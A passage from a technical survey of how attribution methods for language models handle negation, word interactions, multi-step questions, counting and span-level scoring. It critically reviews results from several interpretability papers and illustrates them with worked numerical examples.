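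Zhou and colleagues found that by layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, they could tell almost perfectly from the vector at the negated word whether a negation preceded it. Around layer 14, attention passes information about the negated phrase to the last position. To interpret this information, they converted the attention block's output into scores for vocabulary words. The scores favoured "solid" when the prompt negated "gas", and "America" when it negated "in Asia".

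Another language model judged which tokens were related to each prompt. For over 80% of the prompts, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase among the ten most favoured tokens in some layer from 10 to 18. For over 30%, it found a word related to the original concept among the most suppressed tokens. Requiring only one match among up to 90 tokens is lenient, but the same criterion applied to both counts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model mainly builds a representation of "not gas" and, to a lesser extent, suppresses "gas".

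If the middle layers read this representation from the position of the negated word, "amphibian", their attention weight is on that word, and only the attention in earlier layers shows its link to "not".

Attention in later layers also worked against the negation by promoting the answer to the un-negated prompt. From a certain layer onward, the researchers let the last position attend only to itself and the first token, which raised accuracy on negated prompts to 64–69%. These results are for each model's best layer on the same prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller on new ones. A score averaged over all layers mixes attention that uses the negation with attention that works against it.

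The study covers only explicit negations such as "not", "no" and "cannot". It leaves out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody", so it doesn't show how a model combines "never" with "fails".

Other attribution methods may mark negations more clearly than attention does. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) presents a map of a film review that highlights emotional adjectives and negation cues, and argues that raw attention does not show whether a word pushes the verdict up or down. But even when a method gives "never" the correct sign, the sign does not identify the word "never" reverses.

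### Intensifiers, idioms and names

Intensifiers are less of a problem. Suppose, again with invented values, that "very" alone scores 0, "good" alone +1 and "very good" +1.5. The interaction is +0.5, and the Shapley values are 0.25 for "very" and 1.25 for "good". In "very bad", with the signs reversed, "very" gets −0.25. Someone who sees only one of these maps might think that "very" has a sentiment of its own, but they would be right to conclude that the adjective matters more and that removing "very" would not change the verdict.

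Idioms such as "break a leg" are harder, because their meaning doesn't follow from the meanings of their words. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested whether language models combine such words in a less additive way than others. For tokens $i$ and $j$ in a sentence $N$, they computed

$$\frac{\lVert v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}) - v(N\setminus\{j\}) + v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\rVert}{\lVert v(N)\rVert}$$

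where $v$ is the model's whole list of probabilities for the predicted token. The numerator is the size of the interaction with the rest of the sentence in place. Since a size is never negative, the measure can't distinguish words that need each other from words that duplicate each other.

They applied it to Wikipedia text with GPT-2 and BERT, two small older models. Distance had the largest influence on interactions, which were weaker when the two tokens were further from each other or from the predicted token. In BERT, pairs within a fixed expression interacted more than average pairs at the same distance. In GPT-2, this held only at larger distances. An additive map therefore loses more on fixed expressions than on ordinary word pairs, at least in these models and at those distances.

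In BERT, by contrast, pieces of a single word interacted less than average. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the model can guess a missing piece from its context. If so, deleting a piece changes little, and every piece of an important word can get a low score.

Multi-word names create a further problem for deletion, because part of a name can be another name. Deleting "New" from "The office is in New York" leaves "The office is in York", which names a city in England. The score for "New" then measures the effect of changing the city, which may be large or small depending on the question. Treating the whole name as one unit, as with "Palm Coast", avoids the problem.

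### Grammar and the choice of stand-in

Grammatical rules often concern whether two words match. Suppose a model outputs 1 for acceptable sentences, such as "The keys are here", and 0 for unacceptable ones. Instead of deleting words, we replace "keys" with "key" or "are" with "is". Either replacement alone produces an unacceptable sentence, "The key are here" or "The keys is here", and changes the output to 0. Making both replacements produces "The key is here", for which the output is 1 again.

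The leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1, but the Shapley values are 0 and 0, as for the two flips of the switch, even though the sentence is acceptable because the two words agree. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If we blanked out the words instead, the interaction would depend on how the model scores "The … are here" and could be quite different. A score for grammar therefore depends heavily on the stand-in, called the baseline.

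*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) measured how much it matters. The networks are tiny by present standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design addresses the lasting difficulty that nobody knows for certain which interactions a model uses on natural text.

They trained networks on two artificial languages with known rules. In one, the first two symbols of a string must be identical and the rest are random. In the other, round and square brackets must nest correctly. Each network learned to tell well-formed strings from copies with one symbol changed, until it made no errors on the training or test strings. The reported results are for a single-layer recurrent network, but transformers gave similar results.

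Jumelet and Zuidema then checked whether each interaction method gave the highest score to the pair that the rule connects, such as a bracket and its partner. They ranked the true partner among all the other symbols and scaled the rank so that 1 means always first and about 0.5 is chance.

They compared seven methods. Group ablation removes two symbols together and measures the change. Archipelago sorts symbols into groups and measures the effect of keeping only one group. The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index average the interaction of two symbols over subsets of the others. The other three methods use second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another input changes. One, Integrated Hessians, adds these up along a path from the baseline to the actual input. They left out contextual decomposition, a method for scoring phrases, because it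 allows interactions only within runs of consecutive words.

The table gives results for some of the baselines. "Zeros" replaces a symbol's vector with zeros, and "other type" replaces round brackets with square ones and vice versa. The last two columns are for English sentences.

| Method | Identical symbols, zeros | Identical symbols, well-formed samples | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type | English, zeros | English, padding token |
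|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On the artificial languages, changing the baseline could raise the same method's score on the same network from near chance to perfect. Archipelago failed in all the columns shown, but reached 1.00 on identical symbols when its baseline came from corrupted strings. Plain second derivatives, which need no baseline, scored 0.93 on identical symbols and 0.41 on brackets.

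The "other type" baseline succeeds with the two Shapley methods because changing both partners in a pair to the other type leaves the string well-formed, while changing only one breaks it. In a string with a square pair inside a round pair, the interaction of the two round brackets is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when the other brackets are in place. The two opening brackets are not partners, and changing both breaks the string, so their interaction is only 1. A vector of zeros, by contrast, does not represent any bracket, and nothing in training required the network to handle it.

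This baseline works because its designers already knew the rule. A more general choice is to sample replacements that fit the remaining symbols. The two Shapley methods still scored 0.99 on brackets with this approach, but such sampling is much harder for natural language.

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the rules, but this doesn't quite follow for the brackets. Changing any one bracket also makes the number of opening and closing brackets of some type unequal, so a network could reach perfect accuracy by counting. Such a network would treat all closing brackets of one type alike, however, and could hardly rank the true partner first every time. The perfect rankings are therefore themselves good evidence that the network had learned the nesting.

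The English columns come from a case study on linguistic acceptability, which used RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer, trained further to judge whether a sentence is well-formed. Jumelet and Zuidema used sentences of at most 14 words and compared the interactions with a parser's analysis, in which each word except the root depends on one other word. In "The old dog barked", "old" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "barked".

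The best score was 0.76. Zeros were among the best baselines here, though they had done poorly on the artificial languages. Scores were lower for longer sentences and correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's acceptability judgements. A low score could mean that the method missed an interaction or that the model relies less on these grammatical links than a linguist would expect, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

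The computation required by the two Shapley methods also doubles with every added word, so the sentences had to be short. The test covers only pairs of words. A pair is enough for the agreement between "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are probably here", but not for a rule that connects three words.

Later work also uses tests with a known answer. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, trains language models on artificial text from a known grammar. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses real text annotated for subject–verb agreement to compare methods that break an output down into token contributions. Agreement has an obvious right answer because the verb's form depends on the subject. But it therefore tests whether a method finds one distant word, which is easier than showing how two words interact.

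### Comparing methods at equal amounts of text

Without known answers, researchers resort to testing attribution methods by removing words, and a method can do well merely because its scores remove or retain more text. Huang and Chan (2026) correct for this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, which tests models that write from left to right. They build on a "soft" test that treats each token's score $s_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency version keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets its vector to zero. The comprehensiveness version removes token $i$ with probability $s_i$.

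The uncorrected test gave misleading results on film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores did better than those methods on sufficiency, at 0.132 against 0.087–0.089.

Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

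Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for example, average 0.37. With $\alpha = 1/2$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and keep the same order. Every method then keeps, or removes, the same expected number of words. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

They also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. Its score for token $i$ in one layer is

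$$H_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Bigr)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is component $c$ of the token's value vector and $w_c$ measures how strongly that component of the attention result affects the output. The factor $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without softmax, so that one token does not take nearly all the weight. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

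Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness over five datasets for both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On one model it scored 0.919, compared with 0.887 for the next best method and 0.779 for random scores. On the other it scored 0.520, compared with 0.517 and 0.499. No method dominated on sufficiency.

The larger lead depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. A value above 1 means blanking part of the text changed the model's output more than blanking all of it, which suggests the model was reacting to damaged text. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages about 0.55, while raw attention and Value Zeroing, a method that blanks value vectors, average about 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures. Grad-ELLM's lead on the other model is 0.003, so that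 choice alone could decide the ranking.

The SST2 results matter most for negation, because its single review sentences contain many negations and complex constructions. On comprehensiveness, random scores ranked first of nine methods on one model and second on the other. Removing the words that a method ranked highest was therefore hardly more disruptive than removing random ones, even with the amount of text controlled. Random scores ranked last on sufficiency.

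A ranking of single words can miss the meaning of a phrase, as the paper's example shows. A negative film review contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM includes the phrase in its top 10% of tokens, whereas other methods tend to mark only "positive" or a nearby word. Someone who saw only "positive" marked in a negative review would be puzzled or suspect an error. The example is evidence that Grad-ELLM can find the phrase, but it is a single case chosen by the method's designers. And because the scores are never negative, the map marks all three words as supporting, so the reader must work out that "little" reverses "positive" and "very" strengthens the reversal.

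### Reviews that single words decide

Many reviews don't need this kind of repair. In "a warm, funny, moving film", each adjective is praise by itself and none changes the meaning of another. The reader can learn nearly everything from a score for each word, provided the output is on a suitable scale.

Suppose each adjective adds 2 to the log odds of a positive verdict, starting from 0. The probability is then 0.5 with no adjectives, 0.88 with one, 0.982 with two and 0.998 with three. The first adjective raises the probability by 0.38, but deleting one of the three lowers it by only 0.016, so the words look like redundant evidence. In log odds, each adjective adds 2 regardless of order, so additive scores are exact. Unlike the words in "never fails", the adjectives interact only because the probability can't exceed 1.

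In a long review with several such words, an attribution method can get one phrase wrong and still identify enough others to account for the verdict. Another negative review from Huang and Chan contains both "terrible piece of film", where "terrible" is critical by itself, and "nothing positive", where "positive" is critical only because of "nothing".

A rough check for such cases is to compare each marked word's keep-one and leave-one-out scores in log odds. Both are 2 for "funny" in the example, but the invented values for "never" in "never fails to impress" were −1 and +2. Equal scores don't rule out interactions, because a word's interactions can cancel out.

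## Comparison, multi-step questions and counting

The words in "never fails" are adjacent, so a reader can often correct for a misleading heat map by reading the phrase. Answering questions about longer texts requires combining facts that may be pages apart, and a heat map of single words barely shows which facts belong together.

A comparison question, such as "Are both films documentaries?", needs one value from each of two passages. A bridge question needs an entity from one passage to find the answer in another. Suppose the question is how many people can sit in the arena where the ice hockey team Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. One passage names the team's arena, and another gives the arena's number of seats. An aggregation question, such as how many of 100 reviews are positive, needs a count or a sum over many items.

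The arena question has the same AND structure as the key and the bag. Comparison questions with similar wording can have different structures. Suppose a model answers perfectly, and we replace "documentary" with "romance" instead of deleting it. For "Are both films documentaries?", only the original text gives a yes, so this is an AND and each genre has a Shapley value of 1/2. For "Are both films of the same genre?", two romances also give a yes, while one of each gives a no. This is the same pattern as "keys" and "are": both Shapley values are 0 and the interaction is 2. A heat map would mark both genres for the first question and neither for the second, although the model compares the same two words each time.

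### The two documentaries

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, used a film question of this kind to show how a convincing heat map can mislead. Their model, a RoBERTa network trained on HotpotQA, correctly answered that both films were documentaries. Two token methods, Integrated Gradients and DiffMask, gave high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's passage. DiffMask learns which tokens it can mask without changing the output much. A reader of either map would conclude that the model had compared the genres.

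The researchers then replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one passage, in the other, and in both. The model still answered yes every time. LAtAttr, their own method for scoring pairs of tokens, had given the most weight to links with the question, which suggested that "documentary" did not matter. Its map looked less sensible than the other two maps but predicted the model's behaviour better.

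The model wasn't comparing the two words, so this isn't a failure to represent joint evidence. Scores of zero for both would have been right, and any per-token method can give a zero. The choice of replacement token may explain part of the discrepancy. Integrated Gradients typically compares each token with a mask or padding token, and a model that says yes whenever both passages name a genre would react if a genre word were masked but not if it were replaced with "romance". The high scores could then be correct for masking but mislead a reader who wants to know what happens if the facts change.

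### Predicting a model's answers from its heat map

Ye and colleagues turned the example into a test for attribution methods. They wrote altered versions of each text and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They then tried to predict whether it would change from the scores for the original text alone, by adding up the scores of the relevant words and checking whether the sum exceeded a threshold.

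The researchers used the first 50 yes/no comparison questions from HotpotQA. In "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?", the relevant words are "German" in one passage and "French" in the other. They filled the two places with every combination of the two nationalities, making four versions of each question and 200 in all. The correct answer is not the same for all four versions, so a model that always gives the same answer must get at least one wrong. The model did this on 24 of the 50 questions.

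Another 50 questions were bridge questions, used to test whether the model took a shortcut. If a text describes only one arena, a model can find the number of seats without checking which team played there. Ye and colleagues therefore added a sentence about an arena in Munich with 5,000 seats, which fits the main part of the question but not the part about the team. Two of the researchers each wrote one such sentence per question, and the additions changed the model's answer on 28 of the 50 questions. To predict these changes, the researchers used the share of the question's total score that fell on its main part, since an added sentence is more likely to change the answer if the model ignores the rest of the question.

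The third set contained 276 questions about single paragraphs from SQuAD, an older question-answering dataset, with distracting sentences from earlier research added to the paragraphs. This time they predicted that the model would resist the distractors if the names and numbers in the question had high scores.

The table gives the accuracy of these predictions and the AUC, both in percent. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the section on additive scores, so random guessing would score 50. "Majority" always predicts the more common outcome, and "confidence" uses the probability that the model assigned to its original answer.

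| Method | Scores | Yes/no: accuracy | Yes/no: AUC | Bridge: accuracy | Bridge: AUC | SQuAD: accuracy | SQuAD: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | – | 52.0 | – | 56.0 | – | 52.1 | – |
| Confidence | – | 64.0 | 49.8 | 66.0 | 65.9 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| LIME | tokens | 72.0 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| SHAP | tokens | 72.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | tokens | 72.0 | 75.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
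| DiffMask | tokens | 66.0 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 57.6 | 53.6 |
| Archipelago | pairs | 56.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.2 |
| AtAttr | pairs | 66.0 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| LAtAttr | pairs | 84.0 | 87.9 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

AtAttr scores each attention link between two tokens, and LAtAttr does the same one layer at a time. LAtAttr's lead is largest on comparison questions, where its AUC is 12.7 points higher than the best token method's. On bridge questions the lead is only 3.8 points, and Ye and colleagues do not find LAtAttr's advantage over SHAP, Integrated Gradients or AtAttr statistically significant.

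AUC is the better guide here because each method's accuracy uses the threshold that worked best on the test questions themselves. For example, the model's confidence has an AUC of 49.8 on the comparisons, no better than guessing, but its accuracy at the best threshold is 64%. The sample is also small, so the difference between 84% and 72% is only six questions.

Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise scores suit this kind of reading better than token scores, but the table supports a narrower claim. On the comparisons, the other two pairwise methods did worse than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The test also never used the pairs as pairs. For every pairwise method, the researchers added up all the scores involving a relevant word and compared the total with a threshold, just as they did for tokens. LAtAttr therefore got the best result with a single number per question, which suggests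 that it measured the importance of those words more accurately. The experiment did not examine whether readers learn more from a map of pairs.

The smaller gap on bridge questions also makes sense, because the prediction there depends on which part of the question the model uses, and token scores can record that.

None of the methods could show that the model's answer depended on the order of the paragraphs, because they score only words or pairs of words. When Ye and colleagues changed the order, the model often gave a different answer, probably because it had learned that the answer tends to come early.

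### From RoBERTa to current models

The figures in the table are dated, since RoBERTa was released in 2019 and picks its answer from the text instead of writing it. Later work has moved to models that generate their answers, usually with a coarser test. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) applied an attention-based method to Vicuna and Llama-3-8B. Removing the text that the method selected changed the log-probability of the original response a lot, on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. Such a result shows that the selected text affected the response, but not how the model used it.

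*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) takes questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, and replaces a passage that contains a key fact with an irrelevant one, so the text no longer supports an answer. This tests whether a model detects the missing fact. Swapping "French" for "German" is a stricter test of comparison, because the question still has an answer, and a model that compares the two values must change its answer. Newer interaction methods such as SPEX, which the next section covers, also use HotpotQA.

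### Rankings that keep the right passages

Per-token scores can still be useful for questions that need several passages. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 2WikiMQA, a long-prompt version of 2WikiMultihopQA. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens and had the model answer from the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for QWen3-14B. "Uniform" removes tokens regardless of their content.

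| Tokens removed | Uniform | Gradient norm | AtMan | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 80.5 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 34.1 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| 97% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

With 95% of the tokens removed, the model answers 51.2% of the questions correctly using ABO's ranking and 36.2% using AT2's. ABO also scores higher at this level on the other two models, with 40.3% against 30.0% on QWen3-8B and 47.0% against 32.5% on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The methods differ little when half of the tokens are removed, since accuracy falls by only a point even with gradient norm.

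These results are evidence that token scores have some use for multi-step questions. A method that found only one of two necessary facts could hardly do so well. If words in the question could also be removed, part of the lead might come from keeping them, which would also help explain why uniform removal ends at exactly zero.

Selecting the right passages can improve a model's performance as well as shorten the prompt. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the two relevant passages for each HotpotQA question, it did substantially better than with all the passages.

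Pruning works without any record of how the passages combine because the model combines them again when it reads the shortened text. Suppose the two highest-ranked sentences are the one about the team's home games and the one about the arena's seats. The model can connect them just as it did in the full text. The ranking only has to include both sentences and, like AttnTrace's lists, would look the same if either sentence alone had been enough.

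The heat maps of the two documentaries would even have passed a pruning test. Both "documentary" tokens have high scores, so pruning keeps them in the text and the model still answers yes. Only changing the facts showed that the model had not compared the documentaries.

### Deleting one item out of a hundred

Counting removes the advantage of a short list. Take a text with 100 reviews, of which 60 are positive, and three questions about it.

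| Question | Full text | Without one positive review | Without one negative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the reviews is positive? | 60% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| How many reviews are positive? | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Are most reviews positive? | yes | yes | yes |

With $k$ positive reviews out of $n$, deleting a positive one lowers the share by

$$\frac{k}{n} - \frac{k-1}{n-1} = \frac{n-k}{n(n-1)}$$

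This is 0.4 percentage points for the 100 reviews and 0.004 points for 10,000 reviews with the same share. The exact count falls by 1 regardless of the text's length. The answer to the third question changes only after 20 positive reviews are deleted. Leave-one-out scores for the same review can therefore be close to zero, large or exactly zero, depending on the question.

How strongly the reviews interact depends on which output is measured. If the output is the model's number, each positive review adds 1 no matter which others are present, and additive scores are exact. Attribution methods usually explain the probability of an answer instead. The answer "60" requires all 60 positive reviews, so it is an AND of 60 items, and each review has a Shapley value of 1/60, or about 0.017.

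A list of the five highest-scoring reviews explains the count badly on either measure. All 60 positive reviews have the same score, so the choice of five is arbitrary and leaves out 55 equally important reviews. The list also leaves out the 40 negative reviews. Deleting one of these leaves the count at 60, but rewriting one as praise would raise it to 61, so the answer also depends on their content. A model given only the five listed reviews will count five, so the kind of pruning that preserved half of the answers on 2WikiMQA would make this answer wrong every time.

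A complete heat map can do better, because the reader can count the positive reviews if each one has a clear mark and nothing else does. One number per item is therefore enough in principle. But the marks have to stand out from the background, and in the hidden-password test the small scores on irrelevant tokens added up to most of the total.

### Where attention goes when a model counts

Real models do not count perfectly, and recent studies have examined their internal workings while they count. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records through a long text and asked models how many records there were. With texts of 1,000 tokens, models that answered immediately had a median accuracy of 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20. Letting the same or closely related models reason first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage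 points, averaged over all counts from 1 to 20 and text lengths up to 20,000 tokens.

The researchers then measured how widely attention spreads over the records just before the model gives its count. If $p_j$ is record $j$'s share of the attention that a head gives to all $N$ records, the head's coverage is

$$\frac{1}{N}\exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j\Bigr)$$

Coverage is 100% if all $N$ records get equal shares of attention and $1/N$ if one record gets all of it. For texts with two to ten records, coverage in the heads that attended most to the records averaged 81% for Qwen3-8B and 80% for Gemma-4-E4B. With ten records, a head that divided its attention evenly among eight of them would have 80% coverage.

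Switching these heads off at the final position changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. A heat map from these heads would thus mark most of the right places, but the model would still often miscount. Shan and colleagues suggest that the problem is in the vectors. From the vector at the end of a record in Qwen, they could tell which record it was (the sixth or the seventh, for example) only 46% of the time.

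When the models reasoned first, their attention moved from record to record as they listed each one, so an attribution map of one moment in the reasoning shows a single record. The vectors at the listed items were much easier to tell apart, with 98% accuracy for Qwen. But a model with an independent 2% chance of missing each record would get a list of 20 entirely right only about 67% of the time.

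Counting repeated words is an even simpler task, and it separates attention from the answer more sharply. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples, and in the same list with "banana" in fifth place. Qwen2.5-3B answered 10 both times, although the correct count had fallen to 9, so a faithful score for the fifth word would be close to zero in this model. Qwen2.5-7B's answer fell from 10 to 8, twice the true change.

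Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for both lists. Its attention looked normal, spread over most of the list, and in all five models the spread was almost the same with and without the banana. The wrong answer appeared in a feed-forward block near the end of the network. When Venkatesh translated the vector there into vocabulary scores, the highest-scoring number was 12 before and after the attention step and 8 after the feed-forward block. An attention map can't show an error like this one, which arises after the attention step.

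Venkatesh argues that the model has the correct count and that this block overwrites it, because a simple linear formula could recover the count from earlier vectors almost perfectly. But each list in this test repeated a single word, so the count always equaled the list's length. The formula may have recovered the length instead, and a model that relies on length would miss the banana the same way Qwen2.5-3B did.

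### Aggregation over long documents

The reviews, records and apples are small versions of a task that people often want done, such as finding trends in thousands of customer messages. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task. One half, Oolong-synth, consists of short texts from ten datasets, such as text messages that may be spam, each with a date and a user ID. The model has to categorize each text and then answer questions such as which category is most common, how many texts a category has, or how the mix changed after a certain date. The other half has questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a role-playing show.

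As documents grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores on Oolong-synth fell from 90.9 to 62.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 85.6 to 46.4 for GPT-5 and from 74.4 to 48.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. A numerical answer that is off by $e$ earns $0.75^e$ points, so a miss by one earns 0.75 and a miss by five about 0.24. Wherever models earn this partial credit, the share of exact counts must be lower than the score.

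Some of the decline comes from unanswered questions rather than wrong counts. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit before giving an answer in 64% of cases, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions. When Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct category of every text, scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the relevant lines and adding them up.

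When GPT-5 answered questions about the transcripts using a search tool for up to five steps, instead of reading the whole text, its score fell by 16 points for one episode and by 18 for two. Keyword search is not attribution, but like a short list of evidence, it works only if the selected passages are enough to answer the question. They are enough on 2WikiMQA but not on these transcripts.

The strongest models have changed since these tests, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still describes Oolong-synth as a benchmark that frontier models have not saturated, although they have largely saturated RULER, an older test of long texts. Dividing the work improves scores. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which used 199 Oolong-synth questions with documents of up to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59.2% with the whole document in its prompt, and a coding agent that divided the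 work scored 71.8%. Dividing the work also introduces errors, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* found that mistakes in classifying the pieces and in merging the partial results build up as documents get longer.

No published study appears to have tested attribution methods on Oolong. The benchmark would suit such a study because its makers know the category, user and date of every line in Oolong-synth, so they know which lines a correct count must include.

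A single score per line would also fail to explain an answer made of pairs. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduces a harder variant, Oolong-Pairs, whose 20 tasks ask for all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the number of entries. Suppose a document has four entries, A, B, C and D, and the correct answer is the pairs AB and CD, while in another document it is AC and BD. Every entry belongs to exactly one pair in both documents, so four equal scores would be a fair summary of either but would not show which entries go together.

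## Scoring spans and groups of tokens

The simplest way to keep joint evidence in an explanation is to score larger units, such as phrases, sentences, or groups of tokens from different places in the text. For example, a score for the pair AB can show that A goes with B, which four equal scores for the entries A, B, C and D cannot. How well this works depends on how a method computes the unit's score.

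### Adding up a span or removing it

A method can add up the scores of the tokens in a span, or it can remove the span as a whole and measure the change in output. For a span $B$, the removal score is

$$\Delta_B = v(N) - v(N \setminus B)$$

In "Her acting never fails to impress", the leave-one-out scores were +2 for "never" and +2 for "fails", which add up to +4. But masking both words lowers the output only from +1 to 0, so the phrase is worth +1. The sum is too high by 3, which is the size of the interaction between the two words. For any two tokens, with the rest of the text in place,

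$$\text{LOO}_1 + \text{LOO}_2 = \Delta_{12} + I_{12}$$

The sum of individual token scores is too low when tokens are redundant. If a poster reads "Entry free (£0)" and the question is what entry costs, "free" and "£0" each score 0, but removing both removes the answer.

In these two examples, the tokens' Shapley values add up to the effect of removing the whole span, because computing them involves a run without either token. The sum is too low when the answer also needs a third token outside the span. Each of the three tokens then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two in the span add up to 2/3, even though removing the span loses the answer completely.

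The tokens in a unit do not have to be adjacent. In their example about the lawyer in Florida, Miglani and colleagues suggest treating "Dave" and "His" as one unit and the city and state as another. This requires someone to know in advance which tokens belong together.

A removal score also doesn't show how the words inside a unit combine. "Never fails" scores +1, as a single word of praise could, and the score doesn't show that each word is negative alone.

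### Phrases within phrases

Some methods keep that detail by scoring phrases alongside words. An early one is contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch et al., 2018) introduced for LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. Without deleting anything, it splits every vector inside the network into a part $\beta$ that comes from the phrase and a part $\gamma$ that involves the rest of the text, and it carries both parts through to the output. The value of $\beta$ at the output is the phrase's score.

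Each type of layer needs its own rule for this division. Where a network replaces negative numbers with zero, a later version of the method computes

$$\beta' = \max(0, \beta), \qquad \gamma' = \max(0, \beta+\gamma) - \max(0, \beta)$$

Suppose that "not" adds −2 to the input of such a step and "good" adds 3. Scored alone, "not" gets 0 and "good" gets 3. The phrase "not good" gets max(0, 1) = 1, which is 2 less than the sum of its words' scores. An explanation that shows all three scores therefore shows that "not" weakens "good".

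Singh and colleagues automated the choice of phrases in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018). Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, starts with single words and keeps the highest-scoring groups. It extends each of these by one neighbouring word, uses the interaction to decide which extensions to keep, and repeats. This produces a tree with a score for every phrase.

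HEDGE, a method from 2020, builds the tree from the top down by splitting the text into smaller and smaller pieces. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this procedure works with any network and needs no rules for individual layers.

Both trees are feasible because they contain only runs of consecutive words. A 20-word sentence has 210 such runs but over a million subsets. The restriction works for "never fails", but no branch can contain both mentions of Tuesday without the sentence between them.

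There is little evidence for these trees. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a test in which 11 people compared explanations of two models, one accurate and one with random weights, and had to pick the accurate one. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, agglomerative contextual decomposition was the only method that beat chance. But telling a trained network from a random one is a weak test of an explanation, and it does not show whether the phrase scores match what an output depends on.

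### ContextCite's score for each sentence

For long documents, the usual unit is the sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate sentence scores from random ablations. They keep each sentence with a probability of 50%, delete the others, and record how likely the model still is to write its original response. After repeating this for many random selections, they fit a linear model to the results:

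$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_m \Bigl(y_m - b - \sum_i w_i z_{mi}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $y_m$ is the log odds of the response in run $m$, and $z_{mi}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if not. The weights $w_i$ are the sentence scores. The last term is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero.

The penalty saves a lot of computation. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the method used 32 ablations for a text of 98 sentences. Without a penalty, 32 measurements could not determine 98 weights, but only two sentences turned out to matter much. Their effects were nearly additive, since removing both changed the log odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone.

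Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few sentences matter, both in news summaries and in answers to questions. But they counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the probability of the response by a factor of two or more. A sentence that has a copy elsewhere therefore counts as irrelevant, so the count may be too low for repetitive documents.

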